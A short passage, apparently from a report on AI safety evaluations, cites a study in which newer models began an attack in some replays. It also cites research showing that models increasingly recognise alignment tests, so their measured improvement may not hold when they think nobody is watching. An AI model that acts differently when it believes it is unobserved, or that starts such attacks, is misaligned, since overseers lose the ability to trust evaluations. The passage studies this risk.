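Later models may be better at checking themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models also recognised alignment tests much more often. Nobody can yet tell how much of the improvement would remain if a model thought it was not being tested.
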